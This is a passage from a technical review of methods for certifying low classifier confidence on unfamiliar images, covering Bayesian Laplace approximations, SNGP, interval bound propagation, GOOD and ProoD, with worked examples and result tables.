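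A density model can better separate familiar from unfamiliar images when it is fitted to a network's features instead of raw pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue that the failures of likelihood come from properties of pixel space, not from likelihood itself. They used a diffusion model to estimate likelihoods in the feature space of pre-trained networks, and detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best existing methods.

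Moving to features complicates the proof of low confidence, because an input can travel far in pixel space while its features stay the same. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, addresses this with a theorem from the earlier Natural Posterior Network. Far along a ray, a ReLU network computes a single affine map, so the features of αx are αVx + a. If the rows of V are linearly independent, Vx is nonzero for almost every x. The features then go to infinity as α grows, and the density there tends to zero, provided the density has bounded derivatives. In this type of model, the density determines how much evidence supports a prediction, so the evidence tends to zero too.

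The condition on V is stronger than the one in the overconfidence theorem, and it fails if even one feature becomes constant far from the data. CCU avoids this problem by measuring distance in pixel space, where the measured distance always increases as an input moves away from the training data.

Another approach discards the network's softmax output. *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (2022) uses the polytopes of a trained ReLU network to estimate a separate density for each class, then computes the class probabilities from those densities. On simulated data, including a two-class problem built from Gaussian clusters, the method removed most of the overconfidence that the original networks showed outside the training region.

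## Can Bayesian or distance-aware networks give a similar guarantee?

CCU gets its guarantee from a density model outside the network, whereas Bayesian methods use uncertainty about the network's own weights. Training produces one setting of the weights, but many others fit the training data about as well and may give different predictions for inputs far from it. A Bayesian network averages its class probabilities over all plausible settings. Under some assumptions, this keeps confidence below 100% in the limit far from the data, but bringing it down to 1/K takes a further change. Distance-aware networks use a different output layer, whose uncertainty grows as an input's features move away from those of the training examples.

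### Averaging over plausible weights

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before training, and updates it with the training data to get a posterior. The exact posterior of a large network is too complicated to compute. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly worsen the fit to the training data, and about as wide as the prior in directions that hardly affect the fit.

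Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that treating only the last layer this way already limits confidence. With two classes, that layer computes a single logit, w·φ(x), where φ(x) contains the features of input x. If the weights w have mean μ and covariance Σ, the logit has mean m = μ·φ(x) and variance v = φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). The averaged probability is then approximately

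p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8)), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

This formula is called the probit approximation. Far out along a ray, a ReLU network is affine, so its features grow in proportion to distance. The mean m grows at the same rate and v grows with the square of the distance, so the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast and the fraction levels off. The theorem says that the confidence in the limit is at most

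sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction that the data determine best.

The earlier two-unit classifier shows what this means. At a distance x to the right of zero, its logit difference is 0.5x. If each output weight has a standard deviation of s, the variance is s²x², and the probit approximation gives the following confidence:

| Distance | Plain network | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 2 |
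|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.1% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 82.1% | 59.8% |
| 100 | above 99.999% | 99.96% | 83.1% | 59.8% |

Far enough from the training data, any positive weight makes the network certain of class A and any negative weight makes it certain of class B, so the exact average tends to the share of plausible weights that are positive. For s = 0.5 this limit is 84.1%, close to the approximate value. It is above 50% because the training data make positive weights more plausible than negative ones.

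The theorem is also weaker than it looks, because the inequality behind it holds for every input, not just in the limit. The same cap on confidence therefore applies to images like those in the training set. In the example with s = 0.5, the cap is 90.5% everywhere. A cap low enough to prevent confident errors far from the training data would also prevent confident answers on the training data.

### Dependence on the prior

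Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence never rises when the prior variance increases, and that it approaches the plain network's confidence as the prior variance goes to zero. Increasing the prior variance lowers confidence on familiar images too, so they choose a value that aims for accurate, confident predictions on held-out familiar images and low confidence on uniform noise. More training examples usually make the posterior narrower, which reduces λ and moves the cap closer to 100%.

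Their two-class experiments used pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart. For CIFAR-10, a plain network averaged 98.9% confidence on uniform noise multiplied by 100, and the last-layer Laplace approximation reduced this to 50.6%. The AUC rose from 11.3% to 99.5%, but average confidence on familiar images fell from 96.3% to 76.4%. The theorem does not explain the 50.6%, because its cap has to be above the confidence on every familiar image. The predicted labels stayed the same because the probit formula never changes the sign of the logit.

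The theorem covers only two classes, so the evidence for more classes is experimental. On noise inputs multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method cut average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for a network trained on ten-class CIFAR-10, but confidence stayed at 99.9% for one trained on MNIST. Kristiadi and colleagues write that all their Bayesian methods perform well in this test, but the MNIST result contradicts this. A more elaborate Laplace approximation over all layers gave an average confidence of 55.6% on MNIST, but took 21.5 seconds to process the test set instead of 0.9.

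The benefit was small on ordinary photographs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

### Adding infinitely many ReLU units

For confidence to fall to 1/K, the variance has to grow faster than the square of the distance. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this by adding an independent random function to each logit. The function is a sum of infinitely many ReLU units, each with its own random slope, that switch on at regular intervals out from the origin, so a more distant input switches on more of them. In one dimension, the added variance at distance x is σ²x³/3, where σ sets the scale.

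The added function has mean zero, so it leaves the mean logits unchanged. The method also centres and scales the inputs so that the training data lie near the origin, where the function's variance is tiny. The function can therefore extend an existing Bayesian network without retraining.

The resulting theorem holds for any number of classes K and any nonzero input x. As x is scaled up without bound, every class probability tends to exactly 1/K. The proof replaces the network with its linear approximation around the mean weights and uses a multi-class version of the probit formula. With two classes, the logit's mean grows linearly with distance and its standard deviation grows as distance to the power 1.5, so the fraction inside the sigmoid shrinks as 1/√distance.

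Confidence falls slowly. With an extra variance of 0.01x³, confidence in the s = 0.5 example first rises from 69.8% at distance 2 to 78.6% at distance 10, then falls to 67.1% at distance 100, 56.2% at 1,000 and 52.0% at 10,000. CCU's confidence falls much faster, and its theorem gives an explicit distance.

The limit also applies to the full average, but the practical algorithm averages a limited number of random samples. As in an ensemble, only disagreement between the samples lowers the confidence far from the data. With two classes and 20 samples, the class favored by more samples would get an average share of about 59%, not 50%.

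To improve results closer to the data, Kristiadi and colleagues also add random functions of the network's hidden features. They tested this version on five unfamiliar datasets for each familiar one. The average false positive rates at 95% true positives were as follows:

| Familiar data | Plain | Ensemble | Last-layer Laplace | Extended | Extended, tuned on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 23.0% | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
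| SVHN | 17.8% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 74.7% | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the extension made almost no difference until its scale was tuned on smoothed noise images. That tuning slightly worsened calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy on familiar images. Tuning on small ImageNet pictures instead improved detection further but worsened calibration more.

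### An output layer that measures distance

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin et al., 2020) starts from a worst-case argument. If nothing is known about the correct label of an unfamiliar input, uniform probabilities minimise the largest possible expected error under common scoring rules. The best overall prediction is then the same weighted average that CCU uses, so a good model needs to estimate how familiar an input is.

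Their method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), gets this estimate from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which a kernel specifies how strongly the values at two points are correlated. SNGP uses the kernel exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between two feature vectors. With a single, exactly known training value y, the predicted mean at distance r is y·exp(−r²/2) and the variance is 1 − exp(−r²). At r = 3, the mean is 1.1% of y and the variance is 99.99% of its maximum. Far from all training features, the probabilities therefore become uniform, as in an RBF network.

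A distance-aware output layer can detect unfamiliar inputs only if their features are also unfamiliar. But a network can discard whatever distinguishes a teapot from a cat, a problem known as feature collapse. No output layer that receives only the features can then tell them apart. The last-layer Laplace approximation has the same limitation.

SNGP's remedy relies on residual blocks, which compute x + g(x). If g changes by at most α times the change in x, with α below 1, the block's output changes by at least (1 − α) times the change in its input. Ten blocks with α = 0.5 can shrink a distance by a factor of up to 1,024, but never to zero. Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit on g by scaling down any weight matrix that stretches vectors by more than a chosen factor c.

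The implementation does not satisfy the proof's conditions. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) set c to 6 for CIFAR and ImageNet because smaller values in convolutional layers harmed accuracy. The proof also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input, but networks usually reduce the number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues call strict distance preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable". Even perfect preservation of pixel distances would have limited use, because CCU's pixel-space distances fail to separate chimpanzees from dogs.

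SNGP also approximates the Gaussian process itself, replacing the kernel with 1,024 random cosine functions. In a one-dimensional test, this made the uncertainty fluctuate periodically. Along a straight line in feature space, a finite set of cosines eventually comes arbitrarily close to repeating its earlier values. Confidence is therefore not guaranteed to converge, although near-repeats should be extremely rare with so many cosines.

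The 2022 experiments compared SNGP with versions that had only one of its two changes. The chatbot row covers requests outside the 150 services a language model had learned to recognise.

| Familiar data and unfamiliar data | Plain AUC | Normalisation only | Gaussian process only | SNGP | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 94.6% | 94.5% | 96.4% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
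| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 89.4% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 79.9% | 79.8% | 83.5% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| Chatbot requests | 89.7% | 92.2% | 94.1% | 96.9% | 96.4% |

On images, nearly all the improvement came from the output layer. Distance preservation, which the theory needs to prevent feature collapse, made little difference. It helped more with chatbot requests, where Liu and colleagues set c to 0.95 but normalised only one layer after the pre-trained network. SNGP was almost as accurate as the plain network, and in the 2020 experiments it took 6.3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.9 for the plain network and 38.1 for the ensemble.

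### Activations that are equally uncertain everywhere

Changing the activation function can also change the prior. A prior over functions is stationary if the correlation between a function's values at two inputs depends only on the difference between those inputs. A model with such a prior is equally uncertain everywhere before training, and returns to that uncertainty away from the data. ReLU networks do not have a stationary prior.

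*Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (Meronen, Trapp and Solin, 2021) proves that periodic activations give a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer a stationary kernel, meaning one that depends only on the difference between inputs. With the activation √2·sin(wx + b) and a uniformly random offset b, for example, the product of the outputs at x and x′ averages to cos(w(x − x′)) over b. The distribution of the weights w then determines the kernel. Gaussian weights give SNGP's kernel, and Student-t weights, which take extreme values more often, give the Matérn family, whose functions are rougher. Triangle waves and a periodic version of ReLU also give stationary kernels.

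For finite networks, the evidence is experimental. Meronen and colleagues trained networks with 30 hidden units on a two-dimensional classification problem, using 10,000 steps of a sampling method. The networks with periodic activations avoided the overconfidence that other activations can produce away from the training data.

A different approach trains a Bayesian network to imitate a Gaussian process over a chosen range of inputs. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) warns that this training guarantees nothing outside that range, where the network may become too confident or too uncertain. It proposes periodic activations with trainable shapes as a remedy.

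### Recent evidence on Bayesian confidence

*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) suggests that better approximations of the posterior alone won't solve the problem. It tested networks on regions of a curve where they had seen no data. Wide ReLU networks showed none of the expected increase in uncertainty, whether the posterior was approximated with a simple Gaussian or sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Their predictions were still accurate in part of the unseen region, so the missing increase did not always coincide with an error. But because sampling also showed no increase, the Gaussian approximation is probably not the only cause, and the prior and architecture matter too.

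*Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025) identifies a separate weakness of methods like Laplace. When the inner weights are restricted to a discrete set of values, the distribution of predictions is exactly a mixture of Gaussians. In some settings this mixture has several peaks, because different weights fit the training data well but predict different things elsewhere. A Gaussian around one trained network can miss the other peaks and so understate how much the predictions differ.

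Results on detection are more favourable to Bayesian networks when training data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four ordinary ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using at most 5,000 training images. The Bayesian scores outperformed their ordinary counterparts. This fits the theory, since a small dataset leaves more settings of the weights plausible.

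*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) tests a "projected" posterior on four image datasets, measuring calibration on familiar images and detection of unfamiliar ones. Projection keeps only weight changes that barely affect predictions on the training data. This addresses a drawback of the Laplace approximation, which lowered confidence on familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones.

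### No useful bound around a single image

None of these theorems gives a useful local certificate. The last-layer theorem's cap holds in every ball, but it is no lower for a chimpanzee than for a dog. The infinite-feature theorem describes only the limit. A certificate for an averaged prediction would need bounds on the features throughout the ball, because the features determine both the mean and the variance of the logits.

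SNGP's distance bounds limit how far features can move, but they are far too loose to give a similar guarantee. If each of the 12 residual blocks in its CIFAR network had a single weight matrix with a spectral norm limit of c = 6, a change to the input could grow sevenfold in every block, or about 14 billion times overall.

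## How can low confidence be certified around an unfamiliar image?

A useful certificate of low confidence around an image needs bounds on the logits that are specific to that image and hold throughout a ball around it. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes such bounds by passing a range of values through the network instead of a single value. In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues used IBP to train GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), the first classifiers with certified low confidence on unfamiliar photographs that resemble their training data.

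### Passing ranges through a network

IBP finds a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network:

1. Give each pixel the range from x − ε to x + ε, cut off at 0 and 1.
2. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, use the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight. Do the opposite to get the lower bound.
3. Apply ReLU to both bounds. This is valid because ReLU never decreases when its input increases.
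4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each following layer.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives a faster version of step 2. It passes the midpoints of the ranges through the layer as usual and multiplies their half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. The full calculation then takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

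For example, take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Its output is the first unit minus the second. At the point (0.5, 0.5) the output is −1, and for a radius of 0.1 IBP gives these ranges:

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| First unit, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
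| Second unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Output | −1.2 | −0.6 |

The true maximum is −0.8. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is −2x₂, and otherwise it is −(x₁ + x₂). Both inputs are at least 0.4, so neither expression can exceed −0.8.

The ranges of the two hidden units are exact, but the bound becomes loose when IBP combines them. The first unit reaches 0.2 only at (0.6, 0.4), while the second falls to 0.8 only at (0.4, 0.4). IBP does not account for both units depending on the same inputs, so it combines two values that cannot occur together. It therefore cannot prove that the output stays below −0.7, although this is true.

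Such slack accumulates from layer to layer. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures it with a ratio called tightness, the width of the exact range divided by the width of the IBP range. Without its ReLUs, the example network computes (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂. The input x₁ cancels out, and the exact half-width is 0.2. IBP counts the variation of x₁ in both units and gets 0.4, so the tightness is 50%. Mao and colleagues prove that, in networks without activation functions, tightness at the start of training falls exponentially with depth.

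Training can make the bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) much tighter. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to minimise these bounds, then compared them with those of a much slower, nearly exact solver. For CIFAR-10 and a radius of 8/255, IBP failed to certify the correct label for 68.4% of the test images and the solver failed for 68.0%. The gap was wider at the smaller radius of 2/255, where IBP failed for 55.9% and the solver for 50.0%.

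### From ranges to a limit on confidence

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so GOOD needs an upper bound on each difference. Subtracting one logit's lower bound from another's upper bound gives a valid bound, but it is looser than necessary. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 0 and 1, and the logits of classes A and B are 3h and 2h. The upper bound on A's logit is 3 and the lower bound on B's is 0, so the bound on their difference is 3. Subtracting the weights first gives a difference of h, which is at most 1. Gowal and colleagues introduced this technique for the last layer, and GOOD uses it for every pair of classes.

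Let Dₖₗ be the resulting upper bound on fₖ − fₗ within the ball, with Dₖₖ = 0. Then

confidence in the ball ≤ the largest value, over all classes k, of 1 / Σₗ exp(−Dₖₗ)

The bound has to cover every class k because a change to the image could raise the probability of any of them. If the output of the example network is the logit of class A minus that of class B, IBP limits A's lead to −0.6 and B's lead to 1.2. A's probability is then at most 35.4% and B's at most 76.9%, so the confidence is at most 76.9%. This limit is exact in this example because the slack in IBP affected only the limit on A's lead.

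With ten classes, the logits have to stay close together for the limit to be useful:

| Largest certified difference between any two logits | Limit on confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% |
| 1 | 23.2% |
| 2 | 45.1% |
| 5 | 94.3% |

The table assumes that every pair of classes has the same bound, but in practice the bounds differ. The formula also adds some slack because it assumes that all of a class's leads reach their maximum at the same point in the ball.

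### Training for a low limit

An ordinary network's IBP bounds are far too loose to certify low confidence, so GOOD minimises them during training. Its loss has the same structure as CEDA's, with a weight κ on the outlier penalty, but the penalty uses the bounds for the whole ball around an outlier, while CEDA's uses only the outlier itself.

Bitterwolf and colleagues could not minimise the limit on confidence directly. Early in training, the certified differences are so large that the calculation runs into numerical problems. If every difference could reach 1,000, for example, the limit would round to 100%, and it would still do so after the differences had halved. GOOD therefore penalises the largest certified difference, D, and dampens it with a logarithm:

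penalty = log(D²/2 + 1)

When D is 1,000, the penalty is only 13.1. Without the logarithm, a D this large would overwhelm the cross-entropy on familiar images, which is 2.3 for a network that assigns equal probabilities to ten classes. When D is small, the penalty is close to D²/2, so training continues to push the logits together even after the limit is low.

Damping alone does not make training stable. If the full penalty applies from the start, the network collapses to uniform outputs, even for familiar inputs, and does not recover. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore increased both the radius and κ gradually. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, they started from a network trained with CEDA and made 900 passes through the familiar data. The radius reached its final value at pass 204 and κ at pass 298. Gowal and colleagues had also found that they needed to increase the radius gradually when certifying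 labels. A small radius gives narrow ranges with little slack, so the network can adapt before the ranges widen.

### Certifying only the easier outliers

The training outliers were 50 million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. Some still showed CIFAR-10 objects, which conflicts with the familiar data even under outlier exposure, and certification makes the conflict worse. If an outlier shows a dog, the network has to give nearly uniform outputs throughout a ball around that photograph as well as at the photograph itself, which lowers its confidence about dogs in general.

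Bitterwolf and colleagues reduce the conflict by certifying only a share of the outliers, the quantile, which the name of each version gives as a percentage. GOOD80 treats each batch of 128 outliers as follows:

1. Compute the certified penalty for every outlier.
2. Sort the outliers by this penalty.
3. Keep the certified penalty for the 102 outliers where it is lowest.
4. For the other 26, set the radius to zero, so that the penalty depends only on the unaltered image.

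In a sample batch from training on CIFAR-10, the harder group included pictures of CIFAR-10 objects. The network no longer has to give low confidence throughout the ball around each of these images, but it is still trained to give low confidence on the images themselves, so some conflict remains. GOOD100 certifies all outliers, while GOOD0, a variant of outlier exposure, certifies none.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data and a radius of 0.01, the share of certified outliers had the following effect:

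| Network | Accuracy | Ordinary AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| GOOD0 | 89.8% | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0% |
| GOOD40 | 89.5% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
| GOOD60 | 90.2% | 88.6% | 42.6% | 34.9% |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD90 | 90.2% | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

Accuracy hardly changes, but a better guarantee comes with worse detection of unfamiliar images that haven't been altered. GOOD100 detects these much less well than a plain network does. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD80 arguably the best compromise, although its AUC on unaltered images is barely above the plain network's and well below the 92.4% of outlier exposure.

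The GOOD networks are also less confident on familiar images. Average confidence on familiar test images was 95.1% for the plain network, 81.0% for GOOD0, 64.1% for GOOD80 and 53.1% for GOOD95. This can make familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart without reducing accuracy, because an image of a dog is still labeled correctly as long as "dog" remains the most probable class.

### What a guaranteed AUC below 50% means

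GOOD80's guaranteed AUC of 42.3% means that in at least 42.3% of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the familiar image gets higher confidence no matter how an attacker alters the unfamiliar one within its ball. Because this is a lower bound, a value below 50% doesn't by itself show that the detector can do worse than chance.

In this case, though, the attacks lowered GOOD80's AUC to 48.2%, so an attacker who can alter every unfamiliar image can make it rank slightly more than half of the pairs wrongly. A constant output would score 50% with or without an attack, but GOOD80 scores 85.6% on unaltered images. The guarantee is still informative, because it rules out any attack that would reduce GOOD80's AUC to 11.0%, as attacks did to outlier exposure.

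The average certified limits help explain the low figure. GOOD80's average confidence on unaltered CIFAR-100 images was 23.1%, but the average limit for the balls around them was 64.4%, about the same as its average confidence on familiar images. The chimpanzee photograph, with a limit of 22.7%, was a much easier case than most.

### House numbers and letters

GOOD works best when the familiar images look unlike the outliers. With house numbers as the familiar data and a radius of 0.03, GOOD100 was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.5% for a plain network. Against CIFAR-100, its ordinary AUC was 99.6%, its adversarial AUC 97.7% and its guaranteed AUC 97.3%. The certified limit on its confidence around outliers averaged 16.7%, while its confidence on familiar images averaged 91.5%. Certification does not explain the higher accuracy, since GOOD0, which is trained without it, reached 97.0%.

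CIFAR-100 is a favourable test because its images come from the same source as the outliers. On smoothed noise, which is unlike those photographs, GOOD100's guaranteed AUC fell to 73.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that house numbers and this noise are hard to separate because both are smooth. The guarantee also holds partly beyond the training radius, with a guaranteed AUC of 80.6% against CIFAR-100 at a radius of 0.06.

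The results for handwritten letters are very different. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST digits with a radius of 0.3 and tested them on letters, which had not been among the training images:

| Network | Accuracy on digits | Average confidence on letters | Ordinary AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.4% | 91.5% | 88.0% | 31.4% | 0% |
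| Outlier exposure | 99.4% | 87.9% | 92.7% | 50.9% | 0% |
| ACET | 99.4% | 75.0% | 95.9% | 61.5% | 0% |
| GOOD100 | 98.7% | 27.1% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |

GOOD100 detected unaltered letters better than any other method, but its certificates for them are almost useless. The average certified limit on confidence was 99.2%, and the true worst-case AUC could be anywhere from 3.3% to 53.8%. This range could be wide because the bounds are very loose or because the attacks missed a great deal. Both are plausible, and attacks are difficult in this test because the network's output is completely flat around most unfamiliar images. The digit classifier also had an error rate of 1.3%, compared with 0.6% for the plain network.

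The ordinary AUC of 99.0% is probably a side effect of training with such a large radius. Because the network has to give low confidence throughout these balls, it gives high confidence only to images with pronounced features of a digit. Its confidence did not always match how a person would judge those features. It was low for the letter "o", which people often cannot tell from a zero, and surprisingly high for "y".

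Training on certified bounds seems to tighten the bounds mainly around images that resemble the training outliers. GOOD100's guaranteed and adversarial AUCs differ by at most half a percentage point on CIFAR-100, whichever of the two photographic datasets the classifier was trained to recognize, but by 50 points on letters. GOOD still improves on CCU, whose guaranteed AUC is zero in all of these tests.

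### Why certified labels cost more accuracy

Most research on IBP aims to guarantee that a familiar image keeps its correct label throughout a ball, which lowers accuracy far more than guaranteeing low confidence around an unfamiliar one. The following table compares Gowal and colleagues' networks, which certify labels, with the GOOD networks of Bitterwolf and colleagues. Each has its own plain baseline because the architectures and training procedures differ.

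| Familiar data | Guarantee | Radius | Accuracy without guarantee | Accuracy with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Correct label on familiar images | 0.01 | 94.9% | 85.2% |
| SVHN | Low confidence on unfamiliar images (GOOD100) | 0.03 | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Correct label on familiar images | 0.008 | 83.3% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low confidence on unfamiliar images (GOOD80) | 0.01 | 90.1% | 90.1% |

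A network that certifies labels must be insensitive to small changes around the images it has to tell apart. If a faint texture distinguishes some cats from dogs, and a change of 0.01 per pixel can imitate it, the network cannot rely on that texture. GOOD applies its penalty only to balls around outliers, so the network can still respond strongly to fine detail in familiar images.

The requirement around outliers is also easier to satisfy, because the network only has to produce nearly constant logits there. It can do this by keeping units off throughout the ball. A unit that stays off has a range of zero width, so it adds no slack in later layers. Around a familiar image, some units must stay on to identify the class, and their ranges widen from layer to layer.

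Keeping those ranges tight restricts the weights severely. Mao and colleagues prove that for a two-layer network without activation functions, IBP is exact for every ball only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. The example network violates this condition because x₁ has a positive effect through one unit and a negative effect through the other. With ten inputs and ten outputs, training under this condition can choose only 19 of the 100 signs for how each input affects each output. Mao and colleagues think this restriction is why IBP training reduces accuracy.

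Later work has not removed the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues' network classified 49.5% of unaltered test images correctly and had certified labels for 32.0%. In *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, the newer method TAPS classified 49.8% correctly and had certified labels for 34.9%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned four leading methods systematically and found that progress at larger radii had stalled. They also note that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test images, which inflates published results.

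GOOD's networks had only eight layers with adjustable weights, because IBP's bounds become too loose in deeper ones. A plain network with the same small architecture is a weak baseline for judging their accuracy. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD80 with other outliers, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.4%, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary deeper network. The same training method failed on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was below 25%.

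## Can certification come without losing accuracy?

GOOD loses accuracy because the network that assigns the labels must also be simple enough for interval bounds to be useful. ProoD (provable out-of-distribution detector), by Meinke and colleagues, uses two networks instead. A small network trained with IBP estimates whether an input is familiar, and an ordinary classifier of any size assigns the labels.

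### A certificate that ignores the classifier

ProoD keeps CCU's averaging formula:

pₖ(x) = q(x) · pₖ(x if familiar) + (1 − q(x)) · 1/K

CCU calculates q, the probability that the input is familiar, from two densities. ProoD gets it from the small network, called the discriminator, which has a single output g(x):

q(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x)))

As with CCU, the combined confidence is at most q + (1 − q)/K, whatever the classifier outputs. This limit rises with q. If IBP proves that q is at most Q everywhere in a ball, then

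confidence in the ball ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · Q

Suppose a ten-class classifier receives a photograph of a teapot, and IBP proves that g stays at or below −1.39 throughout the ball around the photograph. Then Q is 0.2, and the confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 28%. The limit holds even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain that the teapot is a dog.

The calculation doesn't depend on the classifier, so the classifier can have any architecture. Meinke and colleagues used an 18-layer residual network for the CIFAR datasets and a 50-layer one for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine types of animals. As in CCU, averaging never changes the predicted label, so ProoD is exactly as accurate as the classifier inside it.

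Meinke and colleagues train the classifier with outlier exposure, so it usually gives low confidence to an unaltered but unfamiliar photograph, even when the discriminator wrongly rates the photograph as familiar. An attack can raise the classifier's confidence, but the limit from the discriminator still holds.

### Training the discriminator

The discriminator learns to separate familiar images x from training outliers z by minimising

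average of log(1 + exp(−g(x))) over familiar images + average of log(1 + exp(ḡ(z))) over outliers

Here ḡ(z) is IBP's upper bound on g within a radius of 0.01 around z. The formula uses the discriminator's ordinary output for familiar images, so that output may change a lot when those images change slightly.

Training the discriminator requires one upper bound for each outlier. GOOD requires one for every ordered pair of different classes, which makes 90 bounds per outlier with ten classes and 9,900 with a hundred. GOOD's training failed on CIFAR-100, plausibly because of the number of bounds, although Meinke and colleagues tried only the settings that had worked for CIFAR-10. They describe the discriminator's training as very stable, whereas GOOD's sometimes fails even on CIFAR-10.

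The discriminator has only five layers with adjustable weights. Meinke and colleagues trained ten versions of different widths, with five to eight layers, and found no relation between size and performance. Enlarging the certified part is therefore unlikely to strengthen the guarantee.

### Training the classifier around it

Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator first, then freeze it and train the classifier on the two networks' combined probabilities. They call this semi-joint training, as an alternative to training the networks separately and combining them afterwards. It uses the outlier exposure loss, computed on the averaged output instead of the classifier's own. Freezing the discriminator preserves its certified bounds.

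Semi-joint training improved the guaranteed AUC in nearly every test. On Restricted ImageNet the gain was large:

| Unfamiliar images | Guaranteed AUC, separate training | Guaranteed AUC, semi-joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 50.1% | 57.5% |
| Aircraft | 59.7% | 67.4% |
| Cars | 57.9% | 65.7% |

The certified limits around unfamiliar images depend only on the discriminator, so they are the same in both columns. The gain must come from higher confidence on familiar images.

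The outlier penalty probably explains the higher confidence. Suppose the classifier gives an outlier 91% for one class and 1% for each of nine others. On its own, this output has a loss 1.85 above the minimum. If q is 0.2, the combined output is 26.2% for the top class and 8.2% for each of the others, and the loss is only 0.08 above the minimum. The penalty therefore does less to lower the classifier's own confidence on outliers that the discriminator already detects, and less of that reduction carries over to familiar images.

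Separate training is still useful because it adds a guarantee to an existing classifier without retraining it, and it left the ordinary AUC almost unchanged.

### Trading the guarantee for ordinary detection

The discriminator's loss gives familiar images and attacked outliers equal weight, as if half of all inputs were unfamiliar, so q tends to be low even for familiar images. The discriminator then strongly influences how images rank, even though it is a poor detector by itself. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, its AUC was 62.9%, against 91.1% for outlier exposure.

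Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant Δ to g before they train the classifier. This multiplies the odds that an input is familiar, q/(1 − q), by exp(Δ), so a shift of 3 multiplies them by about 20. If the discriminator's estimates were perfect, this would be the right adjustment for a setting where familiar inputs are more common.

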